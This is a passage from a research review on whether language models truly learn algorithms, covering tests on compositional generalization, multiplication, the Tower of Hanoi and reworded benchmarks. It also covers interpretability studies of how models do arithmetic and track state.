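A failure on new combinations is evidence that training did not produce the rule, as long as the training data was enough to identify it. Researchers disagree about when the data is enough. Geiger and others argued in 2019 that a test is fair only if the training data shows each function with every kind of argument used with it in the test. By that standard, the COGS question about subject phrases is unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that people readily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered in a subject before. Their results also show that failure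 can depend on the training set, since the same kind of transformer scored 1.7 percent with one training set and 92.4 percent with another.

Passing is harder to interpret than failing. A model that has learned a rule will pass, but so will one that has seen enough similar combinations, as on SCAN's random split. High accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these models. A few errors don't either, since people in Lake and Baroni's experiment got about one answer in five wrong.

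A better test would first check that each held-out combination does something that no training combination does. Pruthi and colleagues did this by running pairs of sequences on 1,000 random strings and counting how often the results matched. Every part should also appear in every position during training, so that an unfamiliar position cannot cause a failure.

The follow-up experiment in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) comes close to this design. It trains a transformer on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs formed from eight random rearrangements of 16 items. Because 16 items can be rearranged in about 21 trillion ways, two pairs will almost never have the same effect. A model that guesses on the other 19 pairs is right about one time in 16.

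The researchers could then vary how many pairs the model trains on while keeping the total number of examples fixed. If the model relies on similar examples, accuracy should rise gradually and be highest on pairs that resemble many training pairs. If the model learns the rule, accuracy should jump to nearly 100 percent on all held-out pairs at once. They would have to report each training run separately, because an average of 50 percent could mean that every network was right half the time or that half the networks had learned the rule.

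## Whether models keep their accuracy on longer or reworded problems

A model that runs an algorithm should stay accurate when problems are made longer or reworded, and researchers have tested language models on both changes. Much of the dispute is about studies from 2023 to 2025, which used models that companies have since replaced.

### Multiplication with more digits

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 three tasks that break down into many small steps. The tasks were multiplication, a logic puzzle in which the solver uses clues to work out who lives in which house and what they own, and a dynamic programming problem. The dynamic programming problem is to pick numbers from a list to get the highest total without picking two neighbours. For example, from 3, 2, 1, 5 and 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

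On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as the problems grew. ChatGPT got 55 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right and GPT-4 got 59 percent. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step had the same result. Continuing to train long after its accuracy had levelled off didn't help with larger problems either. This longer training cost $50,000 for the version without written steps and $40,000 for the version with them.

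In mid-2024, Zubić and colleagues ran similar tests on a set of models that included SSMs. The table shows the share of correct answers when the models wrote out their steps. Mamba and S4-H3 are SSMs, and Jamba combines SSM layers with attention.

| Digits | GPT-4o | Jamba | Mamba | S4-H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 94% | 87% | 77% | 63% |
| 4 × 2 | 88% | 76% | 68% | 55% |
| 4 × 3 | 27% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
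| 4 × 4 | 7% | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The paper's introduction gives 27 percent for GPT-4 and 17 percent for Jamba, but these figures are not directly comparable. According to the appendix, the 27 percent is for GPT-4o with written steps and the 17 percent is for Jamba without them.

Random errors cannot explain these numbers. A 3 × 3 problem takes nine one-digit multiplications and a 4 × 3 problem takes twelve, and the additions grow in roughly the same proportion. If GPT-4o were equally likely to make an error at every step, a score of 94 percent on the smaller problems would imply about 92 percent on the larger ones, but it scored 27 percent. This drop, together with GPT-3's failure on problems just larger than those in its training, is good evidence that these models had fitted a limited range of problems rather than learned a general procedure.

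### What the mistakes show

Both studies also looked at where the calculations went wrong. In an example from Zubić and colleagues, S4-H3 multiplies 63 by 9. It correctly calculates 9 × 3 = 27 but carries 3 instead of 2. It then adds the 3 to 9 × 6 and gets 57, so its answer is 577 instead of 567. Dziri and colleagues call the wrong carry a local error, because the inputs to that step were right. The 57 is a propagation error, because the step was calculated correctly from a wrong input.

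Propagation errors were usually more common than local ones in Dziri and colleagues' experiments, and two to four times as common in Zubić and colleagues'. Both groups infer that the models can do single steps but cannot combine them. This does not follow, because a pupil who makes one early slip and then applies every rule correctly would produce the same pattern. If anything, a propagation error shows that the model applied the rule to the value it had just written.

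A third kind of error, the restoration error, is better evidence against these models. It occurs when a step has the right value although the calculation behind it is wrong. When Dziri and colleagues tested four-digit by two-digit problems, a size they had left out of training, 82.3 percent of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written steps. The models must have reached many of those answers some other way, perhaps by recalling them.

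The models also tended to get the outer digits right even when the full answer was wrong. The last digit of 47 × 86 depends only on 7 × 6, and the first depends mostly on the 4 and the 8. The middle digits depend on all four digits, so they better test whether a model can carry out the whole procedure.

Dziri and colleagues then counted how often the partial calculations behind each test answer had appeared in training. The calculations behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. The researchers conclude that the models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen, but they could not look inside the models, so they established only a correlation.

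Dziri and colleagues also argue theoretically that errors must accumulate. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability ε and returns to the right value after a mistake with probability at most c, its accuracy over a very long chain cannot stay above c / (c + ε). With ε at 0.001, accuracy falls towards zero if recovery is almost impossible, but the limit is 90 percent if c is 0.009. They assume that c is tiny because a wrong value would only lead back to the right one by luck. A model that rereads its work and corrects mistakes has a larger c. The argument also holds for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, including a person, so it does not identify a weakness specific to transformers.

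### Shapes, siblings and grandchildren

Zubić and colleagues illustrate failures of composition with three questions, one about space, one about time and one about family relationships. GPT-4, GPT-4o, Jamba and Mamba got all three wrong.

The first question places a rectangle west of a pentagon and south of a square, and asks where the square is in relation to the pentagon. The answer is northwest, and finding it takes two steps. In the second, Anne is Erwin's younger sister and Erwin is Daniel's elder brother, and the question is whether Anne is younger than Daniel. In the third, Alan is Marco's son and Joe is Alan's son, and the question is whether Alan has grandchildren. The correct answer to the second and third questions is that there is not enough information. They therefore test whether a model detects missing information. Failing to do so is a weakness, but a different one from failing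 to compute f(g(x)).

The paper also reports scores on four existing sets of questions.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4 | Jamba | Mamba | S4-H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 51.8% | 51.0% | 42.2% | 35.0% | 28.6% |
| True-or-false formulas | 56.8% | 58.4% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 60.6% |
| Order of events | 79.4% | 77.2% | 69.8% | 59.2% | 54.6% |
| Positions of objects | 80.8% | 61.4% | 50.8% | 42.2% | 35.2% |

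GPT-4o did little better than chance on the true-or-false formulas, where guessing gets about half right. Jamba and Mamba, which are much smaller, beat it on this task but lost to it on all the others. If a shared limit on composition were the main cause of the low scores, the models' ranking should not change so much between tasks. What each model learned in training probably mattered more.

### The Tower of Hanoi

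*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) is the best-known study of this kind. It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, on puzzles of adjustable size.

In the Tower of Hanoi, disks of different sizes lie on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The player must move all the smaller disks to the spare peg before moving the largest, then move them all again to put them on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one. Three disks take 7 moves, five take 31, and n disks take 2ⁿ − 1.

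The other puzzles involve swapping two rows of checkers, restacking blocks, and taking pairs of actors and agents across a river. In the river puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle 25 times per model and size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did better with a long chain of thought than comparable models did without one. On larger puzzles, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models also wrote less as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left.

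Giving the models the algorithm in the prompt did not help. The researchers see this as a sign that models struggle to follow explicit steps. This could also happen if the models already knew the algorithm but made mistakes carrying it out, because a reminder would not help them. To check, the researchers repeated the test on the checkers puzzle, which they thought would be less familiar, and got the same result.

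Performance also varied between puzzles in a way that length does not explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes at least 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models saw few large river puzzles in training because such puzzles are rare on the web. If so, the models' skill depended on how familiar a puzzle was, which would not happen if they were applying a general procedure.

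### One mistake in a thousand moves

A collapse on long puzzles does not by itself show that a model has no algorithm. Suppose a solver runs exactly the right procedure but makes one mistake in a thousand moves and never corrects it. With ten disks it has to make 1,023 moves, and its chance of getting them all right is

0.999¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.36

The table shows the chance of a perfect solution at three levels of accuracy per move.

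| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0% | 2% | 66% |

Each disk added to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of solving it without a mistake. A solver that gets 99.9 percent of moves right therefore solves the 8-disk puzzle 77 percent of the time and the 12-disk puzzle 2 percent of the time. On a graph this looks like a sudden breakdown, although the solver's accuracy per move is the same.

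A constant error rate per move does not fully account for the Apple results, however. With eight disks, the models typically made their first mistake at around move 40. If half of all attempts go wrong by then, the error rate is about 1.7 percent per move. A model with that error rate would solve five disks only 58 percent of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always did. In another case, Claude made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. The error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle.

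### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, argues that the collapse came from the design of the test. At about ten tokens per move, the solution takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve disks and 82,000 for thirteen, which exceeds the 64,000-token limit. Some models also cut their lists of moves short, with a note in the output that this was to keep the answer from getting too long.

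But the models failed well below twelve disks, as Lawsen acknowledges. He suggests that they stopped too early because they wrongly estimated how much they could write. In a reply added to a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues point out that the models made illegal or wrong moves long before the end, typically within the first 100 moves with about ten disks. Stopping early does not explain wrong moves in the part that the models did write. Shojaee and colleagues nevertheless dropped all puzzles with more than twelve disks.

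Lawsen's other main objection was correct. The river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three people, so the original study had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases. Shojaee and colleagues removed those cases. Their conclusion about the river puzzle still holds, because most models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable.

They also tested whether random sampling causes the collapse. A language model normally samples each token at random according to its probabilities, so a long answer gives it many chances to pick a bad one. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, it failed at eight disks, a size it had solved 18.2 percent of the time with random sampling. They conclude that random sampling does not cause the collapse. The test leaves open whether the model executes the procedure imprecisely, because a model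 whose most probable token is sometimes wrong will make the same mistake on every attempt.

Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for fifteen disks. Nearly all of the programs were correct, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result suggests that the models could state the general method, but they may have recalled the program, since it is a standard exercise. Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test whether models can carry out the steps themselves.

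### A million moves without an error

Later in 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used GPT-4.1 mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1 mini is a small OpenAI model that does not write a long chain of thought.

The system prompted the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contained the strategy, the current arrangement of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement. In a standard strategy for an even number of disks, the player alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg to the right (or from the last peg back to the first) and making the only legal move that does not involve that disk. Because 20 disks can be arranged in about 3.5 billion ways, the model cannot have memorized the right move for each arrangement.

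Two measures dealt with mistakes. The system discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model was often confused when it wrote at length. Its error rate was about one in a thousand for shorter answers but rose to about one in ten for very long ones. The system also asked for each move repeatedly until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers agree, the chance that a wrong answer wins is

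1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))³)

For p = 0.999, this is about one in a billion, which leaves a 99.9 percent chance of getting all the moves right. Without voting, the chance would be less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

Voting fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model got no move wrong both times. Some moves were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

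The experiment shows that a small model can apply a stated rule to unfamiliar arrangements accurately enough for simple error correction to fix the remaining mistakes. The researchers supplied the strategy, and ordinary software passed the arrangement from one request to the next, so the experiment did not test whether the model could find the strategy or keep track of a long puzzle by itself. The model's error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew, but in the Apple study, where a model had to write the whole solution in one response, the rate rose. This suggests that the models in the Apple study had more trouble keeping track of the puzzle than applying the rule, though the two studies used different models.

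### Newer models

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that the Apple results were "wrong". He blamed a quirk in how companies had trained models that are now obsolete, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. He gave no figures and said it would be interesting to revisit the results. If he is right, the collapse was not a limit of the transformer design, since newer models are still language models that write a chain of thought.

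Subbarao Kambhampati, who thinks that models mostly retrieve rather than reason, interprets the same history differently. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks the Apple study exposed an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps training enables a model to follow. In his view, newer models have a longer horizon but usually still have not learned the algorithm. To tell these accounts apart, researchers would have to measure whether the error rate per move stays constant as puzzles grow or rises beyond a certain length.

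### Changing the wording

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an earlier benchmark by several of the researchers behind the Apple paper, varies the surface details of mathematics problems to test whether models have merely memorized particular phrasings.

*FormInv* (2026) applies the idea to mathematical theorems. It gives nine models differently worded versions of the same theorems and measures how often their judgments are inconsistent. On 100 hard theorems, the two reasoning models had the lowest inconsistency rates, 17.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 17.6 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, but the best of the other models was close behind at 19.9 percent. On easier theorems, reasoning made no systematic difference.

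In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) changed multiple-choice questions in a different way. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct one. For example, if a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers", a model can't pick out the word Canberra and has to reject the three cities instead.

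When models had to reject every option, accuracy fell by 10 to 93 percent across 16 models. Several large models scored below chance, which means they were drawn to the wrong options. Harder questions may explain part of the drop, because rejecting every option takes more knowledge than recognizing the right one. But models trained for reasoning lost much less accuracy, while a model's size did not reliably predict its loss. Translating the questions between English and Spanish made little difference.

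A model can also get the right answers by a method that would fail on slightly different questions. Quanta Magazine describes a study by Melanie Mitchell's group in which reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles that resemble analogies, but used "surface-level 'shortcuts'" to solve them. For example, a puzzle might show several pictures before and after a change, where the rule is to keep only the largest shape. If the largest shape happens to be red in every example, "keep the red shape" gives the same results. A solver that uses this shortcut will answer correctly when the largest shape is red, but fail when it is blue.

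### Getting it right every time

For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four. Each group has an original question and three variants that change the names, order or layout but keep the logic. Eighteen models, the most recent from November 2026, answered every question six times without tools.

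The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. The researchers then calculated that these models would get all four versions of a question right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row, 85.8 percent of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the best, at 92.4 percent.

Most of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 percent of the time on single tries. If its mistakes were spread randomly, it would have gotten all 16 right only 70 percent of the time, but it did so 92.4 percent of the time because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it got wrong on nearly every attempt. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and the other half from questions that it sometimes did.

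Wording or layout mattered in some cases. When one of the twelve best models made mistakes in a group, it usually had trouble with only one version, and different models often had trouble with the same one. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version but rarely failed the other three. In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered one it was given, or accepted a false premise. A system that relies on familiar examples would be expected to make such mistakes.

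However, about 73 percent of the mistakes were errors in reading an image, such as miscounting objects, and had little to do with following rules. On the 40 groups that involve arithmetic, sorting, rearranging text and similar procedures, GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right 98.3 percent of the time, and two of Google's Gemini 4 models did so 97.5 percent of the time. The arithmetic in these questions is basic, so we cannot tell from the scores how the models would do on the long multiplications that GPT-4o got wrong.

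Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5 percent on these procedures, but 55.1 percent when it had much less room to write out its reasoning before answering. With the same change, its score on questions about images fell only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so the scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions. They also have no comparable figure for people. People got 90.8 percent of the original questions right without a calculator, but each person tried a question only once. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21 percent of the time. They would probably do better, because people too tend to find the same questions hard, but a score of 85.8 percent may not be below the human level.

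## How trained models do arithmetic and track state

Two models with the same test score can reach their answers in different ways, so researchers have to look inside a model to learn what procedure it uses. Much of this work is on arithmetic and on tracking simple changes of state, where the experimenter knows the correct intermediate values and can look for each one.

### Reading a mechanism

A model adding 36 and 59 might work out the last digit, 5, before it produces 95. To look for that digit, researchers can train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict the last digit of a sum from the model's vectors, using thousands of sums as training data. If the probe succeeds on sums it has not seen, the vectors contain the digit. But Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) point out in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* that a probe does not show whether the model uses the information the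 probe finds.

Activation patching tests that. The researcher runs the model on 36 + 59 and stores one of its vectors. Then the researcher runs it on 32 + 59, where the answer is 91, and puts the stored vector in place of the new one. If the answer moves towards 95, it depends on that vector. To measure the effect, researchers compare how strongly the model prefers 95 to 91 in each run. If the preference is 6 for the first sum, −6 for the second and 3 for the second with the stored vector, the patch restores

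(3 + 6) / (6 + 6) = 0.75

of the difference. Researchers can also ablate a part of the model, which means setting its output to zero or to its average value, and check whether accuracy drops only on the problems where they think the part matters.

These tests can rule out a proposed mechanism more easily than they can prove one, because another mechanism might pass the same tests. Li and colleagues describe their own tests as necessary but not sufficient evidence.

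### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 more than 113, so the answer is 13. They trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right while still failing on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call such a delayed jump grokking.

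The network had learned to represent numbers as angles. On one of its circles, each step of 1 is a turn of 14/113 of the full circle, or 44.6 degrees. Ignoring full turns, 55 is at 293.1 degrees and 71 is at 286.7. These add up to 579.8, or 219.8 after removing a full turn, which is the angle for 13. The network needs no separate rule for sums of 113 or more, because 113 steps make 14 full turns and end where they began.

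The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, and it combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

For 55 and 71, this is 0.392 × 0.288 − (−0.920) × (−0.958), or about −0.768, the cosine of 219.8 degrees.

The network then gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The answer 13 scores 1, but 5 and 21 are only 3.2 degrees away on this circle and score 0.998. To separate these answers, the network adds up the scores from five circles with different step sizes. On the second circle, 5 and 21 are almost opposite 13 and score −0.99. If all five circles count equally, 13 has a total score of 5 and no other answer scores more than 2.6.

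The method is therefore smooth and exact. Cosines have no jumps, so a small error in an angle changes the scores only slightly, and the network still picks 13 unless the errors close a gap of 2.4 in the scores. As with the two-unit network for carrying, no true sum falls between two answers.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network. Removing any of the five step sizes from its output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else made them better. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas made of sines and cosines, without changing the accuracy. The test also showed that the method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 training passes, while the network still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only afterwards, as a training rule that penalizes large weights removed the memorized answers.

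*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work showing that other networks can learn a different mechanism for the same task when training settings change. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random initial weights in a two-layer network determine each neuron's final step size.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change during training as a move from rote memorization to principled understanding. The result is good evidence that ordinary training can find an exact procedure, as the second view holds. It also fits the third view, because the network is both a sum of smooth waves and a correct adder. It only partly answers Marcus's 1998 objection, because the test pairs were new but every number from 0 to 112 could appear in training.

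### Rules of thumb in language models

A language model learns addition as a by-product of predicting text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, on short problems such as 226 − 68. Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as one token, not as separate digits. A few attention heads copy the two numbers to the last token, where the feed-forward networks of the later layers produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers, or 1.5 percent of the layer, were enough for nearly full performance.

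Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Several such patterns together can single out an answer. For example, if one neuron raises the scores of results from 150 to 180, another those from 140 to 165, and a third those ending in 8, then all three raise the score of only one number, the correct answer 158.

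Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 percent of the important neurons into types of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 points on average, from 95 percent, and fell less on other problems. The models could still do arithmetic because the other types still supported the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the 25 neurons per layer most relevant to a given problem brought accuracy close to zero.

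Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorized table of answers. Of these studies of addition, this one most strongly supports the first view, because each rule covers only part of the range and the combination sometimes fails. When Llama3-8B made a mistake, it had enough applicable neurons, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less than usual. They also note that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, and that a model that reads numbers digit by digit might work differently.

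### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B, and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models' vectors for the numbers 0 to 99 encode each number as a position along a straight line and around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a spring.

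A model could add on these circles the way the small network does, by rotating one number's position by the other number's angle. The table shows where each number falls on each circle for 36 + 59.

| Circle repeats every | Place of 36 | Place of 59 | Place of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The last circle would be enough if the model's numbers were perfectly accurate, but 95 and 96 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. They are 36 degrees apart on the circle that repeats every 10, and on opposite sides of the circle that repeats every 2. The circles with shorter periods make the answer less sensitive to noise, much as the five circles do in the small network.

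Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this with patching. While the model worked on a different sum, they replaced its vector for the first number with one calculated from their helix formula. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.2 points in GPT-J, compared with 8.3 for the model's own vector and 3.1 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests the formula's success was not just due to its flexibility.

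In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9 to 14 mostly move the two helices to the last token. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later ones convert it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the calculation that builds the sum's helix, so they have shown the inputs and outputs of this step but not the trigonometry itself. The helix also explains less of what the models do on other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, where the vectors probably contain further structure.

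The two studies may partly describe the same neurons in different ways. A neuron that activates when a sum ends in 5 looks like a rule of thumb on its own, but it could also be responding to a position on the circle that repeats every 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark modelled the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with waves of these four lengths and recovered about 75 percent of the performance. Nikankin and colleagues consider such wave patterns only part of a larger mechanism.

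The helix for the sum suggests a common procedure behind many of the rules, but it does not make the models reliable. GPT-J got 80.5 percent of the two-number sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. These results fit the third view well, since the models run on noisy numbers a procedure that we can describe exactly, and sometimes get the wrong answer.

### Claude's two paths

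In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a second network to imitate its neurons with 30 million simpler units, called features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often has a recognizable meaning. They then traced which features influenced an answer and tested the result by changing those features in Claude itself.

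"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two paths to add 36 and 59. One combines approximate values, "near 36" and "near 60", to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

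Claude gets the tens digit from its estimate of the sum, rather than by carrying as in column addition. The estimate therefore needs to be within 5 of the true sum. If the true sum were 95 and the estimate were 101, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 105, so an inaccurate estimate should produce answers that are wrong by exactly 10.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The internal features for the sum were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to describe addition from explanations in its training text, but learns to add by a separate process.

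The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in texts that contain no plus sign. In one list of references, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volume numbers count from 1959, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model uses the same small rule in very different contexts, which is hard to explain if it only recalls familiar sums. But the rule itself is a memorized entry in a table of one-digit sums, as it is for most people.

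Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose their examples from these successes. The features come from an imperfect imitation of the model, so the experiments on Claude itself are better evidence.

### Why multiplication is harder to learn

In tests by Dziri and colleagues, models often got the outer digits of a product right and the middle digits wrong. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, looked for the cause inside small transformers that had to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps.

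The table works out one of their examples, 8331 × 5015, from right to left. Each column adds the products of the digit pairs that belong to it, then the carry from the previous column.

| Digit of the answer, from the right | Sum of products | With carry | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 16 | 6 |
| 3 | 15 + 3 + 0 = 18 | 19 | 9 |
| 4 | 40 + 3 + 0 + 5 = 48 | 49 | 9 |
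| 5 | 8 + 0 + 15 = 23 | 27 | 7 |
| 6 | 0 + 15 = 15 | 17 | 7 |
| 7 | 40 | 41 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 4 | 4 |

The answer is 41,779,965. The fourth digit depends on four products in its own column and, through the carry, on all the products to its right. The running value, in the third column of the table, contains everything a model needs to write the current digit and continue.

With standard training, transformers with two and 12 layers each got less than 1 percent of new problems right. The models quickly learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, then the third from the right, but never learned the fourth to the seventh. Training stopped making progress even though only the errors on these middle digits remained. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models had settled on a solution that ignores some of the digits the answer depends on. Size did help in earlier work they cite, where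 a model with two billion parameters levelled off at 95 percent accuracy.

Either of two changes to the training solved the problem. In the first, the examples initially included written intermediate steps, and the researchers deleted a few tokens of these steps at each stage until only the question and answer remained. The same two-layer design then got all 1,000 test problems right without writing any steps. In the second, the examples never included steps, but the researchers also trained the model to predict the running value at every digit. That model reached 99 percent accuracy.

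The researchers then examined the model whose training had started with written steps. In the first layer, each attention head reads one pair of digits and stores information about their product at an early token. When the model produces a digit, heads in the second layer collect the products it needs from those tokens. A probe could read the running value accurately from this model's vectors, but not from those of the model with standard training. The successful model also placed the ten digits on two parallel pentagons, one for even and one for odd digits. This code is again made of waves, which repeat every 2 and every 5.

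The result shows that a transformer can fail to learn a function it is able to express. Multiplication is in TC0, so the TC0 limit on transformers does not explain the failures, and here the same small architecture succeeds or fails depending on how it is trained. The successful model contains the intermediate values that an algorithm needs, which is consistent with the second view. The first view also gets some support, because standard training found only a partial fit and both remedies depend on the researchers' knowledge of the procedure. The tests covered only four-digit numbers, so they do not show whether the learned method extends to longer ones.

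*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes transformers' difficulty with multiplication to the layout of the digits and the way transformers read it, not to multiplication itself. In a row of digits, the ones that must be multiplied together are far apart. If the products are instead laid out in a grid, as in long multiplication on paper, each step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters can do the multiplication.

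### Shortcuts for tracking a situation

Transformers seem to track state differently from a person following a ball under moving cups, who updates its position after every swap. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to track the states of 19 finite-state machines, or automata. The sequences had 100 symbols and the transformers had at most 16 layers, too few to process the symbols one after another. The best of 20 runs still exceeded 99 percent accuracy on every automaton.

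The transformers were less accurate on sequences longer than those in training and on unusual sequences of the same length. A likely reason is their method for the simplest automaton, a light switch, which is to count the presses in one step and then look up whether the count is odd. In a random sequence of 100 symbols, half of which are presses on average, the count is between 35 and 65 about 99.8 percent of the time. Training hardly ever includes a sequence with 80 presses, so the model never learns that 80 is even. An LSTM, an older recurrent network that updates a state symbol by symbol, had perfect accuracy in these tests. Transformers did much better when Liu and colleagues trained them to write out each state and to attend mostly to recent tokens.

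Li, Guo and Andreas studied how language models track rearrangements of three or five objects. They predicted what probes and patching would show for each of four possible methods, then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on sequences of 100 rearrangements. The results matched the predictions for two of the methods.

In one method, the model combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so seven layers are enough for 128 rearrangements. Theorists had already proved that transformers could track cups this way, and these models learned to do it.

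The other method starts by working out whether the final arrangement is an even or odd number of swaps from the starting order. Early layers can do this by counting the rearrangements that consist of an odd number of swaps. For five objects, this reduces the 120 possible arrangements to 60. The model then finds the right one by combining groups as before. When the researchers swapped in vectors from the middle layers of such a model, it gave arrangements that were wrong in exactly the predicted way, with even and odd confused.

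There was no evidence that any model updated the arrangement one step at a time. A probe that tests only for the current arrangement after each step would therefore miss the algorithm these models run, because the algorithm's intermediate values are the combined effects of several moves.

The method a model learned could depend on something as minor as the order of its training data. Training a model first to predict even or odd led it to learn the method with the shortcut, which usually worked less well on longer sequences. With either method, models stayed accurate up to roughly the training length and then failed abruptly, as the first view predicts for a fitted pattern. But up to that length, they handled unseen sequences by computing intermediate values that follow the logic of the task.

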